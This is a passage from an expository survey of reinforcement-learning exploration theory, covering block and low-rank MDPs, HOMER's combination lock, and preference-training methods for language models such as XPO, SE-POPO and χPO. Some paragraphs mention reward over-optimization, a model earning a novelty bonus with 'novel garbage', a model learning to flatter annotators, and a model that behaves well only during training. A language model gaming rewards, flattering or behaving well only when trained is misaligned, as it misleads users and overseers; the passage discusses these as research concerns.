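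Ordinary regression is enough in some easier cases, including problems with deterministic latent transitions, problems with a single time step, and problems where the agent starts with a dataset that covers the environment.

In *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, Rohatgi and Foster (2025) then identified an oracle that is necessary and sufficient for finding a policy cover in block MDPs, under a mild technical condition. The oracle solves two-context regression, in which the average label depends on the latent states behind two observations. HOMER's real-or-spliced classification is one such problem, and their algorithm modifies HOMER so that it no longer needs the minimum probability η.

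To show that the oracle is necessary, they turned a regression dataset into a simulated environment. The agent sees the first observation of a pair and guesses the label as its action. The closer the guess, the more likely the environment is to show the second observation instead of a blank. An agent that learns to reach every latent state has therefore learned to predict the labels.

If the agent can return to observations it has already seen, ordinary regression is enough. A simulator with save points can therefore reduce the computation as well as the number of samples.

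### The price of oracle efficiency

Agarwal and colleagues designed FLAMBE for low-rank MDPs in which the agent has to learn the features φ and μ. FLAMBE repeatedly collects transitions, picks the candidate features that give those transitions the highest likelihood, and uses the resulting model to choose where to explore next. It needs one oracle for the maximum-likelihood fit and another to draw samples from the learned model. When it finishes, the model is accurate for every policy, so the agent can optimize any reward without collecting more data.

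Their comparison of earlier methods shows how large the tradeoff for oracle efficiency was. The fourth column below gives values for the running example, with d = 10 and η = γ = 0.1, ignoring constants, logarithms and the size of the function class.

| Algorithm | Setting | Order of the bound | Episodes in the example | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCID | Block MDP | d⁴H²K⁴(1/(η⁴γ²) + 1/ε²) | about 10^16 | Oracle-efficient |
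| HOMER | Block MDP | d⁸H⁴K⁴(1/η³ + 1/ε²) | about 10^21 | Oracle-efficient |
| OLIVE | Low Bellman rank | d²H³K/ε² | about 10^10 | Inefficient |
| FLAMBE | Low-rank MDP | d⁷K⁹H²²/ε¹⁰ | about 10^66 | Oracle-efficient |

OLIVE has the smallest bound and applies to the broadest setting, but nobody can run it on a large function class. With four actions and 100 steps, FLAMBE's bound is larger than the number of possible action sequences, 4^100. It is smaller than the number of sequences only when there are at least 113 steps.

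These figures are worst-case guarantees, not forecasts, and they depend on how tight the proof is. For HOMER's row, for instance, Agarwal and colleagues combined the largest exponents from several terms, whereas the theorem of Misra and colleagues keeps the terms separate and gives about 7 × 10^15 in this example.

Later algorithms have proven bounds that require far fewer episodes than FLAMBE's. *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the order of H⁵d³K²/ε² for an algorithm called Opt-AC, or about 2 × 10^16 episodes. This is about 50 orders of magnitude below FLAMBE's bound, though two intermediate algorithms had already reduced it to about 10^21 and 10^17. The comparison is inexact because FLAMBE's ε measures the accuracy of a whole model. Huang and colleagues also allow a total reward of up to H, whereas the OLIVE analysis allows 1, so the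 same ε is a stricter target for Opt-AC.

Huang and colleagues also questioned the term "oracle-efficient" because it had obscured how hard the oracle's task could be. FLAMBE has to find good policies within its learned model. With K actions and H steps, the best reduction they know of does this planning in H rounds of supervised learning, and the permitted error shrinks in proportion to 1/K^(2H). For 4 actions and 100 steps, that factor is about one in 10^120. Opt-AC only evaluates its current policy in the model and then shifts it toward actions with higher estimated value, beginning at the last step. Its corresponding factor is 1/H², or one in 10,000 for the same example.

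Low-rank MDPs still seem to be computationally harder than block MDPs. Rohatgi and Foster gave cryptographic evidence that the low-rank version of ordinary regression is not enough for exploration, even if the agent can return to earlier observations. This doesn't contradict the result for Opt-AC, which has candidates for both φ and μ, because Rohatgi and Foster give the agent candidates only for φ.

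### HOMER's combination lock

The first experiments were modest. Krishnamurthy said in the Microsoft Research interview that the group made up an environment that was very hard to explore and tested PCID on it alongside two other kinds of algorithm. Methods without deliberate exploration failed. A tabular method with "cheating access" to the latent states did extremely well, and PCID, which had to infer those states, was not much worse.

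To test HOMER, Misra and colleagues built what they called a diabolical combination lock. The largest version has 100 steps and ten actions. At each step there are two good latent states and one bad one. Each good state has a single correct action, which leads at random to one of the two good states at the next step. Any other action leads to the bad state, where the agent stays until the episode ends. The agent earns 1 for getting through the whole lock, and has a 50% chance of earning a bonus of 0.1 when it falls into the bad state.

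Random play has a 10^-100 chance of solving this lock. Memorizing one sequence of actions doesn't help either, because the two good states require different actions at about 90 of the 100 steps, and which good state comes next is random. The agent has to use its observations to choose actions. Each observation is a list of 128 numbers that encodes the state and time step, with random noise added and the whole list scrambled by a fixed rotation.

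The five baselines were PCID, two standard policy gradient methods (A2C and PPO), and the same two methods with an exploration bonus based on random network distillation. The bonus gives the agent extra reward for observations unlike those it has seen before. Each algorithm had at most 10 million episodes to learn a policy with at least half the optimal value.

| Algorithm | Result |
|---|---|
| A2C, PPO | Failed on every lock longer than 3 steps |
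| PCID | Failed at every length |
| A2C and PPO with the exploration bonus | Solved locks of up to 25 steps, failed at 50 and 100 |
| HOMER | Solved every length tested, up to 100 |

PCID failed because it couldn't separate the two good states, so it had to take the same action in both. The margin assumption that HOMER removed was therefore a practical limitation as well as a theoretical one. HOMER recovered the hidden structure almost perfectly, wrongly merging one pair of states in 100 steps.

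With three latent states per step, ten actions and η = 1/2, HOMER's worst-case bound is about 10^12 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The runs in this experiment needed fewer than 10^7. Some of the difference comes from shortcuts in the implementation, such as reusing data and trying to extend an earlier policy by one action before searching for a new one.

The researchers built the task to require systematic exploration, and it has exactly the block structure that HOMER assumes, so HOMER's win is little evidence of how often such problems occur. Krishnamurthy called it "still a relatively toy experiment" and said that HOMER won "because it's kind of designed to do so". He pointed out that many real problems have a latent state that varies continuously, such as a position or an angle, which a block MDP doesn't capture. The group was looking for problems with something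 close to block structure and trying to reduce the amount of data the algorithm needs.

### Tests on standard benchmarks

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, tested whether theoretical bounds predict where deep reinforcement learning succeeds. They assembled 155 deterministic environments from common benchmarks and computed their exact properties. The earlier sample bounds they examined correlated poorly with the success of the standard algorithms PPO and DQN. Deep reinforcement learning tended to succeed where the actions that look best if the agent acts randomly afterwards are also optimal, and this simpler property was more informative than the bounds.

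HOMER's lock is an extreme case of the opposite. At an early step, the correct action and a wrong one are both worth about 0.05 if the agent acts randomly from then on, so comparing them tells it almost nothing about which is correct. Together, the two studies suggest that hard exploration problems exist but that many popular benchmarks don't contain them. That would explain why methods with little deliberate exploration do so well on those benchmarks, and it weakens the argument for choosing an algorithm by its worst-case bounds.

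*Hybrid RL* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a later paper that Krishnamurthy co-wrote, takes a less demanding approach by giving the agent a fixed dataset in addition to its own experience. Its algorithm, Hy-Q, fits one value function to both. Hy-Q outperformed the methods it was compared with on several tasks, including Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game known for hard exploration because random play finds almost no rewards. The algorithm's guarantee requires the dataset to cover a good policy, so whoever collected the data has already done much of the exploring.

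Huang and colleagues ran a practical variant of Opt-AC, an algorithm for low-rank MDPs, on several environments from Gym, a standard collection of simulated tasks. It outperformed existing baselines on most of them. They also argue that a class of practical environments is approximately low-rank. Their theorem assumes exact low rank, so these results support the algorithm's design more than its guarantee.

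## From exploration theory to language-model alignment

### Prompts, tokens and the base model

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes how a language model responds to a prompt as an MDP. The prompt is the starting state. Each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action, and adding it to the text so far gives the next state. A complete response is one episode, and the model is the policy.

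This setting lacks much of what makes the lock with photographs hard. The model observes its whole state, so there is no latent state to decode, and transitions are deterministic because adding a token has only one possible result. The remaining difficulty is the number of possible responses, which is about 10^470 for 100-token responses with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

The base model, meaning the model before preference or reward training, determines how likely each of these responses is to be sampled, and training can't reinforce a response that is never sampled. If the base model gives the correct response a probability of one in a million, a batch of 1,000 samples has about a 0.1% chance of containing it.

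Coverability and coverage by the base model can therefore be very different. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, and the base model gives the better one that same one-in-a-million chance. A distribution that picks each response half the time gives every response at least half the probability that any policy gives it, so coverability is at most 2. But a policy that always gives the better response is a million times more likely to give it than the base model is. Coverability determines how many samples a good exploration algorithm needs, while an algorithm that only samples from its current model can end up needing far more because its sample count can depend on the base model's coverage.

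### XPO: optimism in preference training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person or another model compares two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. Theorists usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which every response y has an unknown reward r(y) and

P(y beats y') = σ( r(y) − r(y') ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. The developer looks for a model π that earns a high reward without moving too far from the base model π_ref, and so maximizes

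average under π of [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, and β sets the price of moving away.

For the best model under this objective, β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) equals r(y) minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO), an existing method, uses this log-ratio in place of a separate reward model. For each comparison in which y⁺ beat y⁻, the loss is

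−log σ( β log[ π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺) ] − β log[ π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻) ] )

The constant cancels in the subtraction, so minimizing the loss fits rewards to the comparisons and trains the model at the same time.

Online DPO repeats this in rounds, each time sampling two responses from the current model and asking for a label. It has no way to seek out untried responses. Xie and colleagues proved that it can fail even with only two possible responses. For a suitable base model, there is a constant probability that every model from the first ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds is at least 1/8 below the optimum. That is about 134,000 rounds for β = 0.01 and 36 billion for β = 0.005.

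Their algorithm, XPO, adds one term to the loss:

α × sum of log π(ỹ) over responses ỹ sampled from the base model in earlier rounds

Minimizing this term lowers the probability of responses the base model already gives, leaving more probability for other responses. It is also a form of optimism, because a model that makes the base model's responses less likely implies a higher best achievable value for the prompt. This follows from the identity behind DPO, which equates that value with r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). The DPO term keeps the implied value consistent with the comparisons, and the new term favours the highest such value, as OLIVE favours the surviving function with the highest value.

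OLIVE's search is computationally intractable, but developers can minimize XPO's loss with ordinary gradient training. XPO's theorem assumes that this training finds the minimum, which is not guaranteed because the loss is not convex. XPO's approach also depends on deterministic transitions, so it does not apply to a robot whose wheels might slip unpredictably.

XPO's guarantee requires a number of rounds on the order of

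(V_max + R_max)² e^(4R_max) C_cov log|Π| / ε²

up to logarithmic factors. R_max is the range of the rewards, V_max limits the log-ratios, and |Π| is the number of candidate models, one of which must be optimal for the KL-regularized objective. Coverability enters as it did in the earlier theory, and neither e^(1/β) nor the base model's coverage appears. This is a real transfer of a theorem. Its practical value depends on C_cov, which is now defined over whole responses. It has two general upper bounds, the number of possible responses and roughly e^(V_max/β), and the second is also huge when β is small. C_cov can be much smaller than either, for example when the candidate models resemble one another, but the theorem doesn't establish that it is small for a real language model.

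The experiments don't settle whether XPO outperforms repeated DPO. Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, the base model scored 9.1, repeated DPO 27.3 and XPO 29.4. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark, they scored 9.4, 24.9 and 27.2. An existing model from the same base, trained with four times as many generated responses, scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and 23.1 on Arena-Hard. Xie and colleagues caution that scores can differ by 3 to 4 points between random seeds, which is more than XPO's lead over DPO on either benchmark.

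### The objection about the reward range

The factor e^(4R_max) is about 5 × 10^8 for a reward range of 5. Xie and colleagues called exponential dependence on the range an intrinsic feature of the Bradley–Terry model and noted that all earlier guarantees had it. This dependence is a serious weakness for questions with one correct answer, where preferences strongly favor one response and the range is therefore large.

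Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the problem to the choice of comparison response. XPO compares each new response with one from the base model. A response that scores 7 points higher than the base model's wins 99.91% of the time, and one that scores 8 points higher wins 99.97%, so telling the two apart takes thousands of comparisons. If the comparison response instead scores the same as the first and 1 point below the second, they win 50% and 73% of the time, and a few dozen comparisons are enough.

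Their algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore works in about R_max stages. Each stage trains a model against a fixed opponent, and that model becomes the opponent in the next stage. The exploration bonus rewards a high predicted chance of beating the opponent rather than a high predicted reward. SE-POPO uses on the order of d R_max⁷ log|R| / ε² samples, where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and d is the number of features in a linear model of preferences. When R_max is 10, R_max⁷ is 10⁷, while e^(4R_max) is about 2 × 10¹⁷.

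So the exponential factor is not intrinsic to Bradley–Terry preferences. The reply's main theorem assumes the linear preference model (an extension relaxes this) and a bounded KL divergence between the optimal policy and the base model. The second condition is fairly mild, since an optimal response with a probability of one in a million under the base model contributes only log(10^6), or about 13.8, to the divergence.

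In three-round tests, again on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, DPO scored 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2, XPO 38.2 and SE-POPO 40.1. On new prompts from the training distribution, with the same preference model as judge, the win rates were much closer, at 72.4%, 73.0% and 73.3%. XPO has beaten DPO on AlpacaEval in two papers, which is mildly encouraging, but the margins are small compared with the seed variation that Xie and colleagues reported. Both exploration methods also produced slightly longer responses than DPO. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the bonus, which lowers the probability of sampled responses and so encourages length as well as novelty.

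### Chi-squared preference optimization: caution with fixed data

Optimism is useful only if the agent can test the responses that look promising. When it has only a fixed set of comparisons, a high estimated reward may be an error about responses the data barely cover. Training a model to maximize these mistaken estimates makes its responses worse while their estimated reward keeps rising, a problem known as over-optimization.

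KL regularization is supposed to keep training from exploiting errors in the reward estimate, but Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that it is too weak. Suppose training moves all the probability to a response that the base model gives once in 1,000 samples. The KL divergence is then only log 1,000, or 6.9. But the error in the reward estimate can grow with the square root of the average ratio between the trained model's probabilities and the base model's (π/π_ref), in this case by a factor of √1,000, or about 32. The chi-squared divergence is based on that average ratio, so a chi-squared penalty grows with the possible error.

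Their algorithm, χPO, changes DPO's link function, which converts the ratio z = π(y)/π_ref(y) into an implied reward:

- DPO: β log z
- χPO: β (z + log z)

(χPO also clips extreme differences.) If the estimated reward of a response rises by 1, DPO's link multiplies z by e^(1/β), ignoring the normalization that makes probabilities sum to one, while χPO's link adds less than 1/β to z. For β = 0.05, DPO multiplies z by about 485 million, and χPO adds less than 20. χPO's link still includes the logarithm because it keeps every probability above zero, which the conversion from rewards to policies requires.

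Huang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a base model that gives a safe response half the time, each of two rare responses with probability 1/(2n), and a worthless response otherwise, where n is the number of comparisons in the data. The safe response earns 1/2. One rare response earns 1 and the other 0, but the learner doesn't know which is which. There is a constant probability that neither rare response appears in the data, and the learner may then settle on the wrong one. When it does, with n = 100 and β = 0.05, DPO gives the wrong response a probability of 99.5% and earns a true average reward of 0.002, while χPO gives it about 5% and earns 0.47. Raising β makes DPO more cautious, but Huang and colleagues proved that no value of β solves the problem in a more elaborate version of the example.

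The general theorem brings a standard goal of offline reinforcement learning to language models. χPO comes close to any policy π* that the data cover, with an error on the order of

V_max e^(2R_max) √( C log|Π| / n )

where C is the average of π*/π_ref under π*. The data need not cover all the other candidate policies. This bound also has the exponential factor, and it promises nothing about good responses that the base model almost never gives.

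Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summarizing online posts, using a 1-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o as the judge. These are the win rates against a baseline, averaged over three seeds:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

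With the usual settings (the first row), the two methods perform almost equally. χPO does better when training is long or regularization is weak, as the theory predicts. χPO slows over-optimization but doesn't eliminate it, since at β = 0.05 it also lost 8 points when training went from two passes to four.

### What pre-training has to supply

Both algorithms start from a given base model. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask what makes one base model better than another for later training. Developers usually judge pre-training by cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the text in its data. The paper proposes the coverage profile instead:

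Cov_N = probability, for a response y drawn from the data distribution π_D, that π_D(y) / π(y) ≥ N

This is the share of responses that the model produces at least N times too rarely, so lower is better. The authors proved that it determines, up to constants, the performance of Best-of-N, a simple form of search that samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

A model with lower cross-entropy can solve fewer problems when many samples are drawn for each. Suppose each problem has one correct answer, and the data always give it. Model A gives that answer a probability of 5% on every problem. Model B gives it a probability of 1 on 90% of problems and one in a million on the rest. B has the lower loss, 1.4 against 3.0. With one sample per problem, B solves 90% and A solves 5%. With 100 samples, A solves 99.4% and B still solves 90%. The coverage profile at N = 100 is 0 for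 A and 10% for B. The loss is an average over all responses, whereas the profile is the fraction of responses that N samples would probably miss.

Chen and colleagues proved that pre-training tends to produce coverage, even though it does not optimize coverage directly. A model that gives a training example 1/N of its true probability scores log N lower on that example than the true distribution would, so the model with the best total score can't do this often. A coin that lands heads once in 1,000 tosses on average has a 61% chance of showing no heads in 500 tosses. If that happens, the best-fitting model gives heads a probability of zero. Its KL divergence from the truth is then infinite, although it misses only 0.1% of outcomes.

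For a simple class of models with fixed features, the KL divergence can also grow in proportion to the length of the sequence, while the coverage guarantee is nearly independent of length. These new theorems about fitting text share the idea of coverage with the work on exploration, but they don't follow from it.

The experiments used models trained on a synthetic graph-reasoning task. KL divergence kept improving during training, while coverage sometimes got worse. Coverage predicted success better than KL divergence for large N and about equally well for small N. The final KL divergence grew linearly with sequence length, but coverage did not change. Selecting checkpoints through a tournament designed to favour coverage also produced better models than selecting the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence.

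Nobody can compute the coverage profile for ordinary text, because the true probabilities π_D are unknown, so developers would have to rely on proxies such as the tournament. The theory also assumes that the pre-training data contain good responses often enough, and the proof concerns Best-of-N. Chen and colleagues describe the role of coverage in reinforcement learning as less well understood, though they cite earlier studies in which a model's Best-of-N performance strongly indicated how well it would do after reinforcement learning.

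### Paying for novelty

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, a paper that Krishnamurthy co-wrote, tested deliberate exploration on tasks with checkable answers. They represent each response by a vector h, the average of the model's last-layer activations over all tokens, compressed to 512 numbers. The novelty bonus is

hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, with Σ = λI + the sum of h_j h_jᵀ over the comparison responses

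With λ = 1, a vector of length 1 gets a bonus of 1 if nothing similar has come before and 0.1 after nine identical vectors, so the bonus works like a visit count for responses that never repeat exactly. HOMER had to learn its representation from exploration data, but here pre-training supplies one. Bonuses of this kind have strong guarantees for linear models with fixed features. Those guarantees don't carry over to a language model, because its features change as it trains.

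At test time, the model's weights stay fixed. The method generates a large pool of answers, repeatedly picks the one with the highest bonus relative to those already picked, and sends the selection to a checker. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, this improved checking efficiency by more than 50% over random selection on two mathematics benchmarks, a coding benchmark and a number puzzle. The weakest models gained nothing or got worse, perhaps because their representations are poor. The method reduces the number of checks but not the computation, since the model must still generate the whole pool, so it is most useful when checking takes a lot of time or money. In a protein-design test, it cut the average number of checks needed to find a plausible sequence from 240.3 to 6.7, although the checker was another computer model, not a laboratory.

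For training, Tuyls and colleagues added the bonus to the reward in GRPO, a common method that samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces the better ones. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. Standard GRPO raised pass@k for small k but pushed it below the base model's for large k. The bonus preserved or improved pass@k. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the model trained with the bonus did as well with 80 answers as the standard GRPO model with 256. AIME has only 30 problems, and a rival method that rewards unlikely correct answers was slightly better there until k reached 64.

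These results bear on a dispute about what reward training adds to a base model. Tuyls and colleagues cite growing evidence that standard methods mostly "sharpen" the base model, making answers it could already give more likely. Their model's answers were less probable under the base model than those of a model trained with GRPO, which suggests that exploration did more than sharpen what the base model could already do.

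Krishnamurthy's 2026 papers on reasoning, *Select and Improve* and the two parts of *Learning to Reason with Curriculum*, address the same question. The first curriculum paper is about provable benefits of self-made practice, and the second extends the subject to compositional generalization, or solving new problems by combining familiar parts.

*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (Punjwani and Goldblum, 2026) reviews independent studies with conflicting findings on whether reward training extends what a model can do. Some found that base models overtake their reward-trained versions when both get many attempts. Others found that long training expands the set of problems a model can solve, or that models acquire new skills by combining old ones.

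Punjwani and Goldblum's experiments support exploration but not adding a bonus to the main model's reward. When they added one, answers became more diverse, but mathematics scores fell slightly and performance on general-knowledge benchmarks declined, which a mathematics reward can't measure. They also found that a bonus for all answers, right or wrong, made training unstable because the model could earn it with "novel garbage".

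Their remedy is to train separate explorer models with a bonus for correct answers only, filter the explorers' solutions, and train a student model on them without the bonus. With the same training budget, the student outperformed DAPO, a strong standard method, and it still did so when DAPO trained for four times as many steps. These results suggest that better pass@k in mathematics is not enough to show that a bonus is harmless. They do not refute Tuyls and colleagues, because the experiments used a different novelty bonus and models of at most 4 billion parameters.

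### Which alignment problems this work addresses

XPO aims to reduce the number of preference labels needed for alignment. Xie and colleagues reason that people can often recognize a good proof or program more easily than they can write one, so feedback might take a model beyond human ability if it didn't require too many labels. χPO addresses over-optimization. Both algorithms define a good response by the annotators' choices, so if annotators prefer flattery to accuracy, a more efficient algorithm needs fewer labels to learn to flatter.

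The Bradley–Terry assumption also matters, because no reward function can reproduce people's choices if they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A natural goal is then a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues proved that data covering this policy well is not enough to find it, because the learner also needs data on its rivals to know that it is unbeaten. In their construction, there are only two candidate preference models, but every algorithm has an expected error of at least 1/8 on one of them, however much data it has.

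The guarantees also concern average reward over a fixed distribution of prompts, so they don't rule out rare but disastrous responses, bad behaviour on unfamiliar prompts, or a model that behaves well only during training. XPO is designed for small values of β, which let a model move far from its base model. Xie and colleagues note that the choice of β matters for safety and reliability, and leave it to the developer.
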